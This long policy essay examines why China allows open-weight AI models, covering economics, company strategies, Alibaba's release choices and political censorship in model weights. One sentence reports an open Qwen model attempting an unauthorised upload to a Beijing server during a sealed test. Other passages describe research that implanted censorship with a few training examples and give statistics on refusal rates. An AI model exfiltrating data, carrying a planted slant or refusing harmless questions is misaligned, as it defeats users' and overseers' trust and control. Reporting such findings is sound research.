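Chinese officials have acted on this view. By March 2025, two months after R1 came out, at least 72 local government agencies had built local versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. State media described local data offices and technical partners training the models further on local data. ChinaTalk considers much of this adoption a fad, and notes that DeepSeek earns nothing when an agency runs the free weights itself. But the state got a modern language model on its own machines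 without paying a licence fee or relying on a foreign supplier.

A foreign open-weight model would have given Beijing only part of this. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama, but in late 2025 there were reports that Meta would keep its next flagship closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned so much from Llama. China could have kept using the old Llama weights, but it would have had no newer ones to move to. For a secure supply of new models, Beijing needs Chinese companies to keep publishing theirs.

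### Undercutting American prices

American developers spend billions of dollars on training and hope to earn the money back from subscriptions and API sales. An open model of similar quality limits what they can charge, because any company with servers can offer it for little more than the cost of running it. Liang said open release costs DeepSeek nothing as long as it takes only a sixfold profit. If it wanted a hundredfold profit, he explained, another host could offer the same model at a twentyfold profit and take its customers.

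Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, since V4-Pro was months behind the American leaders. Luong compares two models with the same score on a common index, and finds that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Chinese models are cheap partly because Beijing subsidises access to them.

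Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use in the spring of 2026 because demand was growing fast. Customers were evidently willing to pay much more for stronger models. Cheap open models had not forced prices down by then, though they may put more pressure on American companies if demand slackens. DeepSeek could also have charged $3.48 for a closed model, but publishing the model lets American hosts sell it to customers who would never send their data to a Chinese server.

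Liang expects China to become the world's largest and cheapest producer of AI, as it is for many manufactured goods. He presented this as the normal result of China having the most factories and electricity, not as a way to hurt American companies.

### The two loops

Luong combines several of these mechanisms to argue that China could lead in AI without leading in chips. The argument depends on two feedback loops. The digital loop begins when a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights. Developers adopt the model because it is cheap and they are free to change it, then produce specialised versions. Chinese labs learn from these versions and from each other, so their next models are better and attract more developers.

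The physical loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. Free models make it cheaper to use AI there, which generates data not available on the internet. Companies train their models further on these data, and as the models improve, they use them in more places. Small models link the two loops, since open release produces thousands of them and a factory can adapt and run one without advanced chips. Luong therefore thinks that American export controls, which mainly restrict the training of the largest models, do little to slow the physical loop.

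Good evidence supports the early steps of the digital loop. Developers adopt Chinese models in large numbers, and Chinese labs build on each other's work. Use by the general public lags behind. American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbots' websites worldwide in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate that Luong cites.

There is much less evidence for the physical loop. Luong's factory example is a plant in Guangdong where AI used data from 5G cameras to improve quality inspection, cutting equipment repair rates by 20% and saving about $140,000 a year. That is a small saving, and Luong does not show that the plant used an open model. A better example is a team at Shanghai AI Lab that adapted a small Qwen model to control robots. This shows that open models can be used in the physical world, but not that data from the robots then improved the next Qwen model.

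That return of data is the weakest part of the argument. A manufacturer has little reason to give its production data to Alibaba, and pictures of faulty parts would improve an inspection system far more than a general model. Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data between companies. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has since promoted platforms for sharing data, and it had already let companies count data as assets on their balance sheets. These measures are evidence that it wants such a loop, but they don't establish that the loop already works.

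### What publication abroad adds

China could get several of these benefits without letting foreigners download its models. Ministries and factories could get models from ModelScope, the Chinese alternative to Hugging Face that Alibaba launched in 2022. Chipmakers could also get models without a public release. Huawei had V4 running on its hardware on release day, so its engineers must have worked with the model before the public could download it. The physical loop takes place in Chinese factories. Supporters of tiered governance would similarly confine the most sensitive models to domestic use.

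However, a model shared with dozens of local governments and thousands of companies in China would probably leak. A state that wants its whole economy to use a model may therefore think it has little more to lose by publishing it to everyone. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little anyway, because the United States, the only country with enough hardware to threaten China with such models, already has stronger ones.

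Foreign downloads give China the use of foreign servers and the work of foreign developers, and put some pressure on American prices. These gains are real but the hardest to measure. Publication may also give legal protection. In January 2025 Washington issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei concluded that uploading a model to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, which leaves Chinese models free to spread. Scarce chips therefore give Beijing a strong reason to want open weights at home, but a weaker one to let the rest of the world have them.

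### If Chinese chips improve

If Beijing permits open release because chips are scarce, its reasons should weaken as the shortage eases. With enough servers, Chinese companies could earn more by selling access to foreigners than by letting them run the models themselves. Tuning models for Huawei's chips may lose its value sooner, since Liang expects Huawei's software problems to be largely over within a year, after which Huawei would depend less on DeepSeek's help. Offline use would remain as valuable because it depends on who holds the weights.

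The shortage will probably last. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, even if Huawei keeps to its plans and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. On that forecast, Beijing will have the same reasons to permit open release for the rest of the decade. If it stops companies from publishing their best models well before then, scarcity was probably not its main reason for allowing this.

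Better chips could also make openness more attractive, because China would have more hardware to sell alongside its free models. Stanford HAI notes that Huawei already markets cloud services that include DeepSeek's models in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. But Huawei makes so few chips that it has little hardware to spare for customers there.

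## The view that companies chose openness and the state allowed it

Companies publish open models for their own reasons, though a government might also want them because it seeks influence abroad or is short of chips. On this account, Chinese developers released weights to win customers, investors and staff. Beijing only had to leave them alone, and officials wrote openness into policy after they saw that it was working.

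### Releases first, policy afterwards

The order of events mostly fits this view. Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and Chinese labs were publishing their own well before DeepSeek's R1. Li Zixuan of Zhipu told AI Proem, a newsletter on Chinese AI, that the company grew out of a data-mining group at Tsinghua University and that open-source developers already knew its early models by the group's initials, THUDM. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success. He thinks companies set the strategy, to catch up with American competitors and gain market share quickly. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes an "organic" ecosystem in which some companies changed course after R1.

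The central government expressed support within two months of R1's release. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang spoke in favour of open-source models, and the state planning agency said it wanted to develop a system of them.

But "fringe" is an overstatement. The slogan "open source and openness" dates from 2017, and The Strategist notes that the 2021 Five-Year Plan made it a priority for institutions to publish their code. A Beijing city plan of July 2024, quoted by Interconnects, set a target of three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged open-source ones. Companies that released weights were therefore doing something officials already favored. Official encouragement did not determine every company's choice, however, since Beijing-based Zhipu still kept its flagship closed in 2024.

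The state has also spent little on the open models that officials praise. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, says that the state has put hundreds of billions into chips but has only begun to support AI labs. ChinaTalk would be very surprised if Beijing spent the billions needed to keep open models going. If the government saw open models as central to its policy, it would probably have spent more on them.

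### What a company gains from publishing

Zhipu's move from closed to open models is useful evidence for this view. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. In *The Z.ai Playbook*, Li, who directs Zhipu's product strategy, told ChinaTalk that after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company realised it could publish a model, become well known and still earn money from its API. Li compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a slice.

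Fame abroad also helps developers sell models at home. Zhipu used to neglect foreign markets because it expected to sell directly to Chinese companies. Li found that those companies pay attention to a developer's reputation abroad, and that Chinese technology media report which models prominent Americans such as Elon Musk are discussing. He thought a developer that kept its models closed would never be part of those discussions.

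The second reason is trust. American companies "just don't accept your API", Li said, because they need their data to stay in the United States. If Zhipu publishes the weights, these companies can use the model through an American host such as Fireworks or run it on their own chips. Lambert, who joined the interview, said he could not sign up for a Chinese API at work but uses several Chinese models when training his own. Some Chinese companies also refuse to send their data to Zhipu or Alibaba.

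Publishing the weights does not make a model trustworthy. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). But a company running the model on its own machines can block such a connection.

Open release also helps a company that has too few servers. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Customers Moonshot turned away might have gone to a competitor. Once other companies host K3, those customers can use it there, and Moonshot can still earn something from the hosts under its licence.

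The drawback is that customers ask why they should pay the developer for something they can run themselves. Zhipu tries to offer a better service than other hosts, with faster responses and built-in search. It also sells programmers a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, so they don't have to count tokens. Li said that subscribers are more likely to stay, and that winning over even 5% of Anthropic's Claude users would give Zhipu a huge market.

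Chinese labs may earn more from hosting than their low list prices suggest. In a coding session the model rereads the same files repeatedly, so the provider stores them and charges a discounted rate for each rereading. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* found that these discounted tokens make up most of what customers pay for.

Companies have also started to attach conditions to their most valuable weights. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use but requires institutions with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before selling it as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max the same month under a stricter licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that a company must seek a separate licence if it earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the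 model or from coding assistants built on it. Such terms let small users spread the model for free while the developer keeps some control over how its largest competitors use it.

Investors give companies reasons both to open their models and to close them. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese labs were closing their models to earn money and attract investors, because they had so little capital. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Zhipu and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu had recently kept GLM-5-Turbo closed, and Alibaba had done the same with two new Qwen models.

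Yet by the end of August, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all published weights for some of their strongest models. DeepSeek had been raising 50 billion yuan from investors who knew it gave its models away. ChinaTalk was right that the labs needed money, but closing models was evidently not the only way to get it. It also pointed out that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

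### Recruiting and keeping researchers

Liang Wenfeng gave another reason for openness in a July 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was famous. He said engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company culturally attractive.

Zhipu's experience shows how publishing models might help a startup recruit. Many of its researchers are still studying for doctorates, and Li said that they regard GLM as their greatest achievement rather than a distraction from their academic work. Publication lets them show it to other academics. Li also said that ByteDance and Alibaba get first pick of recruits because they can pay more. A startup can offer researchers public credit in place of part of their salary, and that credit can help them get later jobs because Chinese AI companies look for papers and published code when they hire.

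There is little evidence that openness affects where people work. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese media reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue. They think the dispute may have contributed to one senior departure, that of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

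Openness also doesn't seem to have brought many people back to China. Yang Zhilin, the Moonshot founder profiled in O'Brien's (2026) *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, studied at Carnegie Mellon University, and Li studied at MIT, but both may have returned for other reasons. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from abroad. A Chinese researcher quoted by Interconnects in 2025 still considered a top American lab the most desirable place to work.

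The state's travel rules weaken this attraction. Foreign employers notice researchers who become known for a successful open model, which is good for the researchers' careers but a risk for Beijing. If researchers need permission to travel, they cannot easily attend conferences or accept jobs abroad. Chinese researchers overseas may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again. Similarly, the cancelled sale of Manus, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta bought it, showed founders that moving a company abroad does not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

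These rules also suggest why officials guard people more closely than weights. A departing researcher takes knowledge that a weights file doesn't contain, including what worked, what failed and how to make the next model. The distinction isn't clean, because Chinese labs also publish their methods. Hugging Face found that the most popular papers on its site come largely from Chinese organisations, including ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team.

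### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba is the best test of whether companies or officials decide, because it has both opened and closed its strongest models, but its record is easy to get wrong. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closed flagships from late 2025. The Strategist, however, describes Qwen3.7 as the only flagship Alibaba had kept closed, and Stan contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier open flagships.

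Alibaba's top tier of Qwen models is called Max, and Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8 describes it as the first Max-class model to receive an open release. The confusion over whether Alibaba had already opened its top models probably arises because it published many smaller Qwen models throughout, and some writers call the largest of those a flagship.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
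| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | By July 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published, for a text-only version |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed, with smaller open models promised |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max just after R1, but customers could use it only through Alibaba's chat app and API (*Alibaba Qwen 2.5*). So R1 did not change Alibaba's policy on its best models the way it changed Zhipu's. When Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3-Max, it likewise showed developers how to reach the model through Alibaba's API.

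Alibaba held back some features even when it opened the Max tier. The published version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while the version on Alibaba's cloud also accepts images and has built-in tools. Alibaba recommends the API in the model card. Lv (2026) reports in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that Alibaba released the weights on 13 August, ten days after it started selling access.

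### Xi's speech or competition from Moonshot

The Strategist attributes Alibaba's promise to open Qwen3.8 to Xi's speech two days earlier. The promise reversed eighteen months of practice at the company. The commerce ministry had recently discussed limits on advanced models with Alibaba, so the company may have taken the speech as a sign that publishing was safe.

But Moonshot had launched K3 the day before Xi spoke and promised to publish its weights. Moonshot and Zhipu had been taking turns at the top of the open-weight rankings while Alibaba kept its best models closed. When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, it had published neither benchmark results nor weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*. This is consistent with a company hurrying to respond to either Xi or Moonshot. Alibaba must already have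 trained most of the model, though, so the speech can at most have affected the decision to publish it.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, when officials were still promising to promote open-source AI, and has faced no visible penalty. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026) reports that the company's announcement promised to open only smaller Qwen4 models. If Xi's speech had obliged Alibaba to publish its best model in July, the obligation should still have held in November.

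Competition alone does not explain the November decision either. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only twelve days earlier, so Alibaba faced the same pressure as in July. The difference may lie in the models. Qwen3.8-Max was a scaled-up version of a design Alibaba had already made public, so its weights revealed little new. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba redesigned three parts of the architecture, and it reports that the average cost of a task on an internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. 박 notes that Alibaba has not published the detailed equations. Alibaba gave no reason for keeping the weights closed, but a company that sells cloud services has an obvious interest in keeping a cheaper design from its competitors.

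Officials may also have asked Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed. The commerce ministry called in three companies: ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed; Alibaba, which has closed its newest one; and Zhipu, which now delays releasing its weights. Cheung and Wang do not list Moonshot among the companies called in. Zhipu sold GLM-5.4 first through its Coding Plan in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), and Willison quotes the company's promise to open the weights after "necessary safety hardening".

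But Alibaba and Zhipu both published strong weights in August, after those meetings. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. Qwen4-Max would also be an odd model for Beijing to single out, since it came first on only four of the sixteen benchmarks in Alibaba's own announcement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, whose weights anyone could already download. The commercial explanation fits this sequence better, though the available evidence cannot rule out a private request.

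### Which companies stay closed

Beijing's policy is much the same for all these companies, so it can't explain why some are more open than others, but their business positions can. ByteDance publishes some models but keeps its flagships closed, including the video generator Seedance 2.0. Li believes that it dominates the sale of API access in China, and it has more chips than the startups do, so it has less need for other companies' servers or foreign attention. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent also sells its main language models only through its own cloud, and that Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed after opening older versions. In 2025, however, Stanford HAI found that Baidu had given up a closed strategy and published some of its flagships.

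The startups have fewer customers and chips, and more to gain from publishing. DeepSeek fits this pattern less well, since it is now famous enough to sell a closed model. Its openness seems to come more from Liang's preferences and his willingness to accept modest profits.

Disputes inside the companies are also commercial. In May 2026, technicians from Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist who was visiting China that their research team favoured open models because of what they could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. Alibaba's technical team and management had disagreed in nearly the same way. Neither account mentions government instructions, although employees would be unlikely to tell a foreign visitor about those.

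Official statements leave companies room to choose between open and closed models. In May 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published an article by Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie on applying Xi's political doctrine to the AI industry. Tang defended closed source alongside open source, writing that the industry should treat them as "two legs" that would together develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security.

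The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July 2026 similarly called an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI" and asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist interprets this request as tolerance for a company that needs to close its models to avoid bankruptcy. But the request was addressed to all governments, so it would also apply to a Chinese company's choice to publish its models if Washington tried to ban them.

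Companies can have these commercial motives under any kind of government. Meta, which also trails the American leaders, published an open-weight model in August 2026 and said it would release the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, as Lv reported. But the Chinese state can overrule a company more easily than the American state can. Lambert points out that in late 2020 Beijing cracked down on its largest technology companies, stripped prominent executives of power and wiped out much of the companies' market value. Commercial advantage would not protect open models from similar treatment if the leadership saw them as a threat to its control.

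## The view that censorship does not depend on closed weights

The fourth explanation for Beijing's tolerance of open models is that most of its control over speech comes from the services and platforms people use to reach one another. Officials can therefore accept that developers cannot filter or record what people do with copies of a model on their own machines. Beijing would presumably give up the commercial benefits of open models if it thought they weakened the Party's control of information.

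In 2023 observers worried more that censorship would hold back Chinese models than that the models would weaken censorship. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie that year, the Stanford scholar Xu Chenggang predicted that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to approach ChatGPT. R1 proved him wrong within two years. Most foreign customers also turned out not to care about the censorship, since a business wants a model that can find a missing order and rarely asks it about Tiananmen. The remaining drawback for the government was that publishing the weights weakened its control at home.

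### The layers of control

Control over what a Chinese chatbot writes begins with training. A developer chooses the text a model learns from, then tunes the model on examples of good answers, which can include refusals and official positions. The state influences both steps. After a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Censors also shape the text before developers collect it, by deleting posts that a model would otherwise have learned from. This may affect American models too. GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's positions when asked in Chinese rather than English, according to research reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’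 finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The state then tests the services that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban material that incites subversion or separatism. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before launch. Under the technical standards described in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the provider submits 2,000 test questions, and the model must handle at least 90% acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

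Pan and Xu describe the Measures as requiring approval of every Chinese model before release, but the registration article they cite covers services offered to the public, which do not include uploading a weights file. The tests still affect the weights, because a company that wants to offer the same model as a chatbot in China has to make it pass.

Providers also put filters around the model. They must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which CEIAS thinks most likely includes the names of leaders and events such as Tiananmen. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie sometimes answered a question by asking the user to change the subject, and then erased the conversation. ChinaFile describes DeepSeek's app writing its reasoning on a sensitive question and then deleting it from the screen. These filters run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy does not have them.

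Platforms control what people can do with a text once they have it. Webster writes that getting online in China and using platforms with large audiences involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance. This system is much older than language models and works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the post. The price of hardware also keeps most people from running the strongest models privately.

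| Layer | Chatbot user in China | Private copy in China | Private copy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Applies | Applies unless someone modifies the copy | Applies unless someone modifies the copy |
| Tests and registration | Apply to the provider | Do not apply to private use | Do not apply |
| Filters on the provider's servers | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Identity checks and platform monitoring | Apply | Apply once the user posts something | Apply only on Chinese platforms |
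| Cost of hardware | Falls on the provider | High for the largest models | High for the largest models |

Publishing a model's weights removes the tests and filters for people who run it privately, but does not change the controls on platforms. The effects of training and tuning remain in the published model, so it matters how much political control developers build into the weights and how long that control lasts.

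### What Chinese models refuse to write

Pan and Xu ran the broadest comparison of refusals, putting 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models in 100 separate conversations per question. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie 32% and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

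The Chinese models also made things up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

Two further results suggest that regulation is part of the cause. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 questions that Pan and Xu classed as less sensitive, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the test released before the Measures took effect in August 2023. But Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate, and one model is too few to be conclusive.

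Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, where a provider can add filters, so their figures may overstate what is in the weights. The US government's CAISI avoided this problem by running three DeepSeek models from their weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). DeepSeek V3.1 went along with misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models overall did so four times as often as the American ones. The commerce secretary used the same announcement to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous, so the agency had a political reason to look for such a gap. Even so, V3.1 avoided the misleading claims in 88% of its Chinese answers.

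CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern would suit a government that mainly cares about what its own citizens read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, reported no censorship results for the stronger 2026 model.

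Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors when run privately. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on sensitive questions it often skipped this step and gave a stock passage praising China or, less often, a refusal. The researchers wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects.

That rate looks very different from the one in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. DeepSeek's API blocked or returned nothing for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the model's reasoning dealt with the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Different definitions probably explain most of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues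 counted a stock official answer as censorship even if it mentioned the subject, while Qiu and colleagues' method would have missed many such answers. Both results imply that a refusal rate alone understates the slant.

The slant also affects answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, and used Claude to score how far each answer drifted into talking about China. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese positions displaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party. Qwen 3.5's rate was about 14% in both languages, so developers under the same rules can get different results. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, where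 hosts may add their own instructions, so the weights alone might drift less.

Censorship appears to be strictest on Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six Chinese models on a ten-question benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six failed, and Qwen3 Max and R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English. Some of R1's failures came from the server, which rejected questions such as "Is Taiwan a country?" before the model could answer. Someone running a private copy of R1 would have got a reply to those questions, but it would probably have given the Chinese government's position.

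### Whether copies keep the slant

An unmodified copy of R1 censors just as the original does. A derivative model may not, and this seems to depend on how its developer made it.

DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. To test whether R1's censorship carried over, Naseh and colleagues gave them 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored and that three American models had not treated as harmful, which makes the test a fair one. The small models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's training examples for the small models contained very few censored answers.

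One test seems to contradict this, but most of the small model's refusals were probably ordinary caution. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that one of the same small models refused 47% of 1,360 politically sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini refused 41% of them. Naseh and colleagues had found that an OpenAI model refused about 83% of a similar public set of questions, because many of them asked for something harmful.

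A newer test supports the distillation result. CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused political questions or whitewashed its answers, to see whether the new model would inherit this behavior. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the findings undercut Washington's fear that Chinese models will spread Chinese political ideas. But CTGT studied distillation, and many derivatives are built directly from the Chinese weights. A company that adapts Qwen for legal work has no reason to change its answers about Taiwan, so they will probably stay as Alibaba left them.

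Developers can remove the slant if they want to. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity released a version without its political censorship, and the modified model performed as well as the original on standard tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to argue that such censorship can be removed, but that removing it does not reveal a neutral model underneath.

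Censorship is also easy to add. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, though it also began to censor other sensitive subjects. Developers could easily build in more censorship if Beijing asked, but Beijing could not stop a determined user from removing it. ChinaFile found no clear sign of whether officials worry about this.

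### Dissidents with a private model

Webster thinks Beijing will probably not stop tolerating open-weight models just because a Chinese dissident could remove the censorship, run an obedient model at home and use it against the Party. Many people expect that it will. Webster disagrees because political organisation takes more than writing a text. The dissident also has to reach an audience, and the platforms with large Chinese audiences verify identities and monitor posts. Using AI to write the message does not hide who sent it. Webster adds that the most capable models need expensive hardware and have political limits built into their weights. If discontent became too widespread for targeted repression to contain, he argues, the regime would be in danger with or without AI.

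Hardware is the weakest part of this argument, because a small model on an ordinary graphics card can write leaflets, slogans and essays. Small models can also have weak political limits, as DeepSeek's distilled models show. For this kind of use, two of Webster's three barriers are low, so his case depends almost entirely on the third, the platforms.

If someone asks a hosted Chinese chatbot to help draft a petition, the provider can refuse, record the request and suspend the account. A model run offline leaves the provider no such record, so the authorities may learn of the petition only when it begins to circulate. Text can also circulate without a platform, on paper or on a memory stick, but these channels reach few people. Chinese dissidents have always been able to write their own leaflets. A model saves them time, but they still have to find readers and avoid arrest.

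Users abroad don't face Chinese identity checks. An exile group or a foreign intelligence agency could use Kimi to write large amounts of Chinese-language material, but they can already do this with American models, so the Chinese weights add little beyond a lower price. Their difficulty is getting the material past China's internet controls and onto platforms that require accounts.

Webster's argument does not cover people who only want to know something. Someone can ask a modified model what happened in 1989 and never post about it. This would worry Beijing only if it fears informed citizens as well as organised ones.

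His last point is also too strong. If only mass discontent could threaten the regime, and AI did not affect that discontent, there would be little reason to test every public chatbot with 2,000 questions. Beijing evidently thinks what chatbots tell people matters. More plausibly, officials see a chatbot with millions of users as a serious risk and a few thousand private copies as a small one. Webster offers his account as a hypothesis drawn from a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, and the regulations fit this version of it.

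### What rulers gain from a freer press

Political scientists have asked a similar question about why an autocrat who could silence critics in newspapers and on the internet would let some of them speak. One answer is that rulers need information. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, presents a formal model of this idea. In the model, a dictator's income depends on how well officials do their jobs, which the dictator cannot observe directly. Secret police could report on the officials, but they might collude with them. A free press exposes bad officials, so the dictator can reward and punish officials properly. But citizens read the same newspapers and may conclude that they should rebel.

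In simplified form, the dictator allows a freer press when the gain from better-run government is larger than the added risk of overthrow multiplied by the value of staying in power. Oil makes power more valuable and the work of officials less important, so a dictator with plenty of oil should censor more. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested this with data on many countries over time and found that the media were less free where oil wealth was greater, especially in non-democracies.

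Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) applies similar reasoning to a ruler who can choose how much reporting to allow. In this model, the regime lets journalists investigate local officials and adjusts the limits according to social tension. It gets much of the benefit of a watchdog press without letting discontented citizens learn how many others share their anger. If uncontrolled information increases, for example through the internet, the regime may restrict the press it controls.

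Neither theory applies well to open-weight models. A ruler can learn from a newspaper which officials steal, but learns nothing from a model that someone runs privately. A hosted chatbot would be far more useful for this purpose because its provider can see what citizens ask and complain about. If Beijing wanted AI mainly as a source of information about its own country, it should prefer closed models.

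Lorentzen's theory also requires that the ruler can adjust censorship as conditions change. When protests break out, the state can give editors stricter orders, and they will follow them in the next day's newspapers. But it can't tighten control over a weights file that thousands of people already have, so it can adjust only future releases. Both theories still apply in their general claim that a ruler tolerates openness when its benefits exceed the added danger. For open-weight models, those benefits would have to be the ones already discussed, such as influence abroad or help with scarce chips.

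### Criticism, organising and friction

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the government and its leaders than other posts. They did remove large numbers of posts about events that could bring people together in the streets, including posts that supported the government.

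Webster's emphasis on reaching an audience makes sense if censors in general fear organisation more than opinion. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chinese models also distinguish between organisation and opinion. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place, from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta or to invented cities. The requests asked for help with either organising people or expressing an opinion, and either supported or opposed the government.

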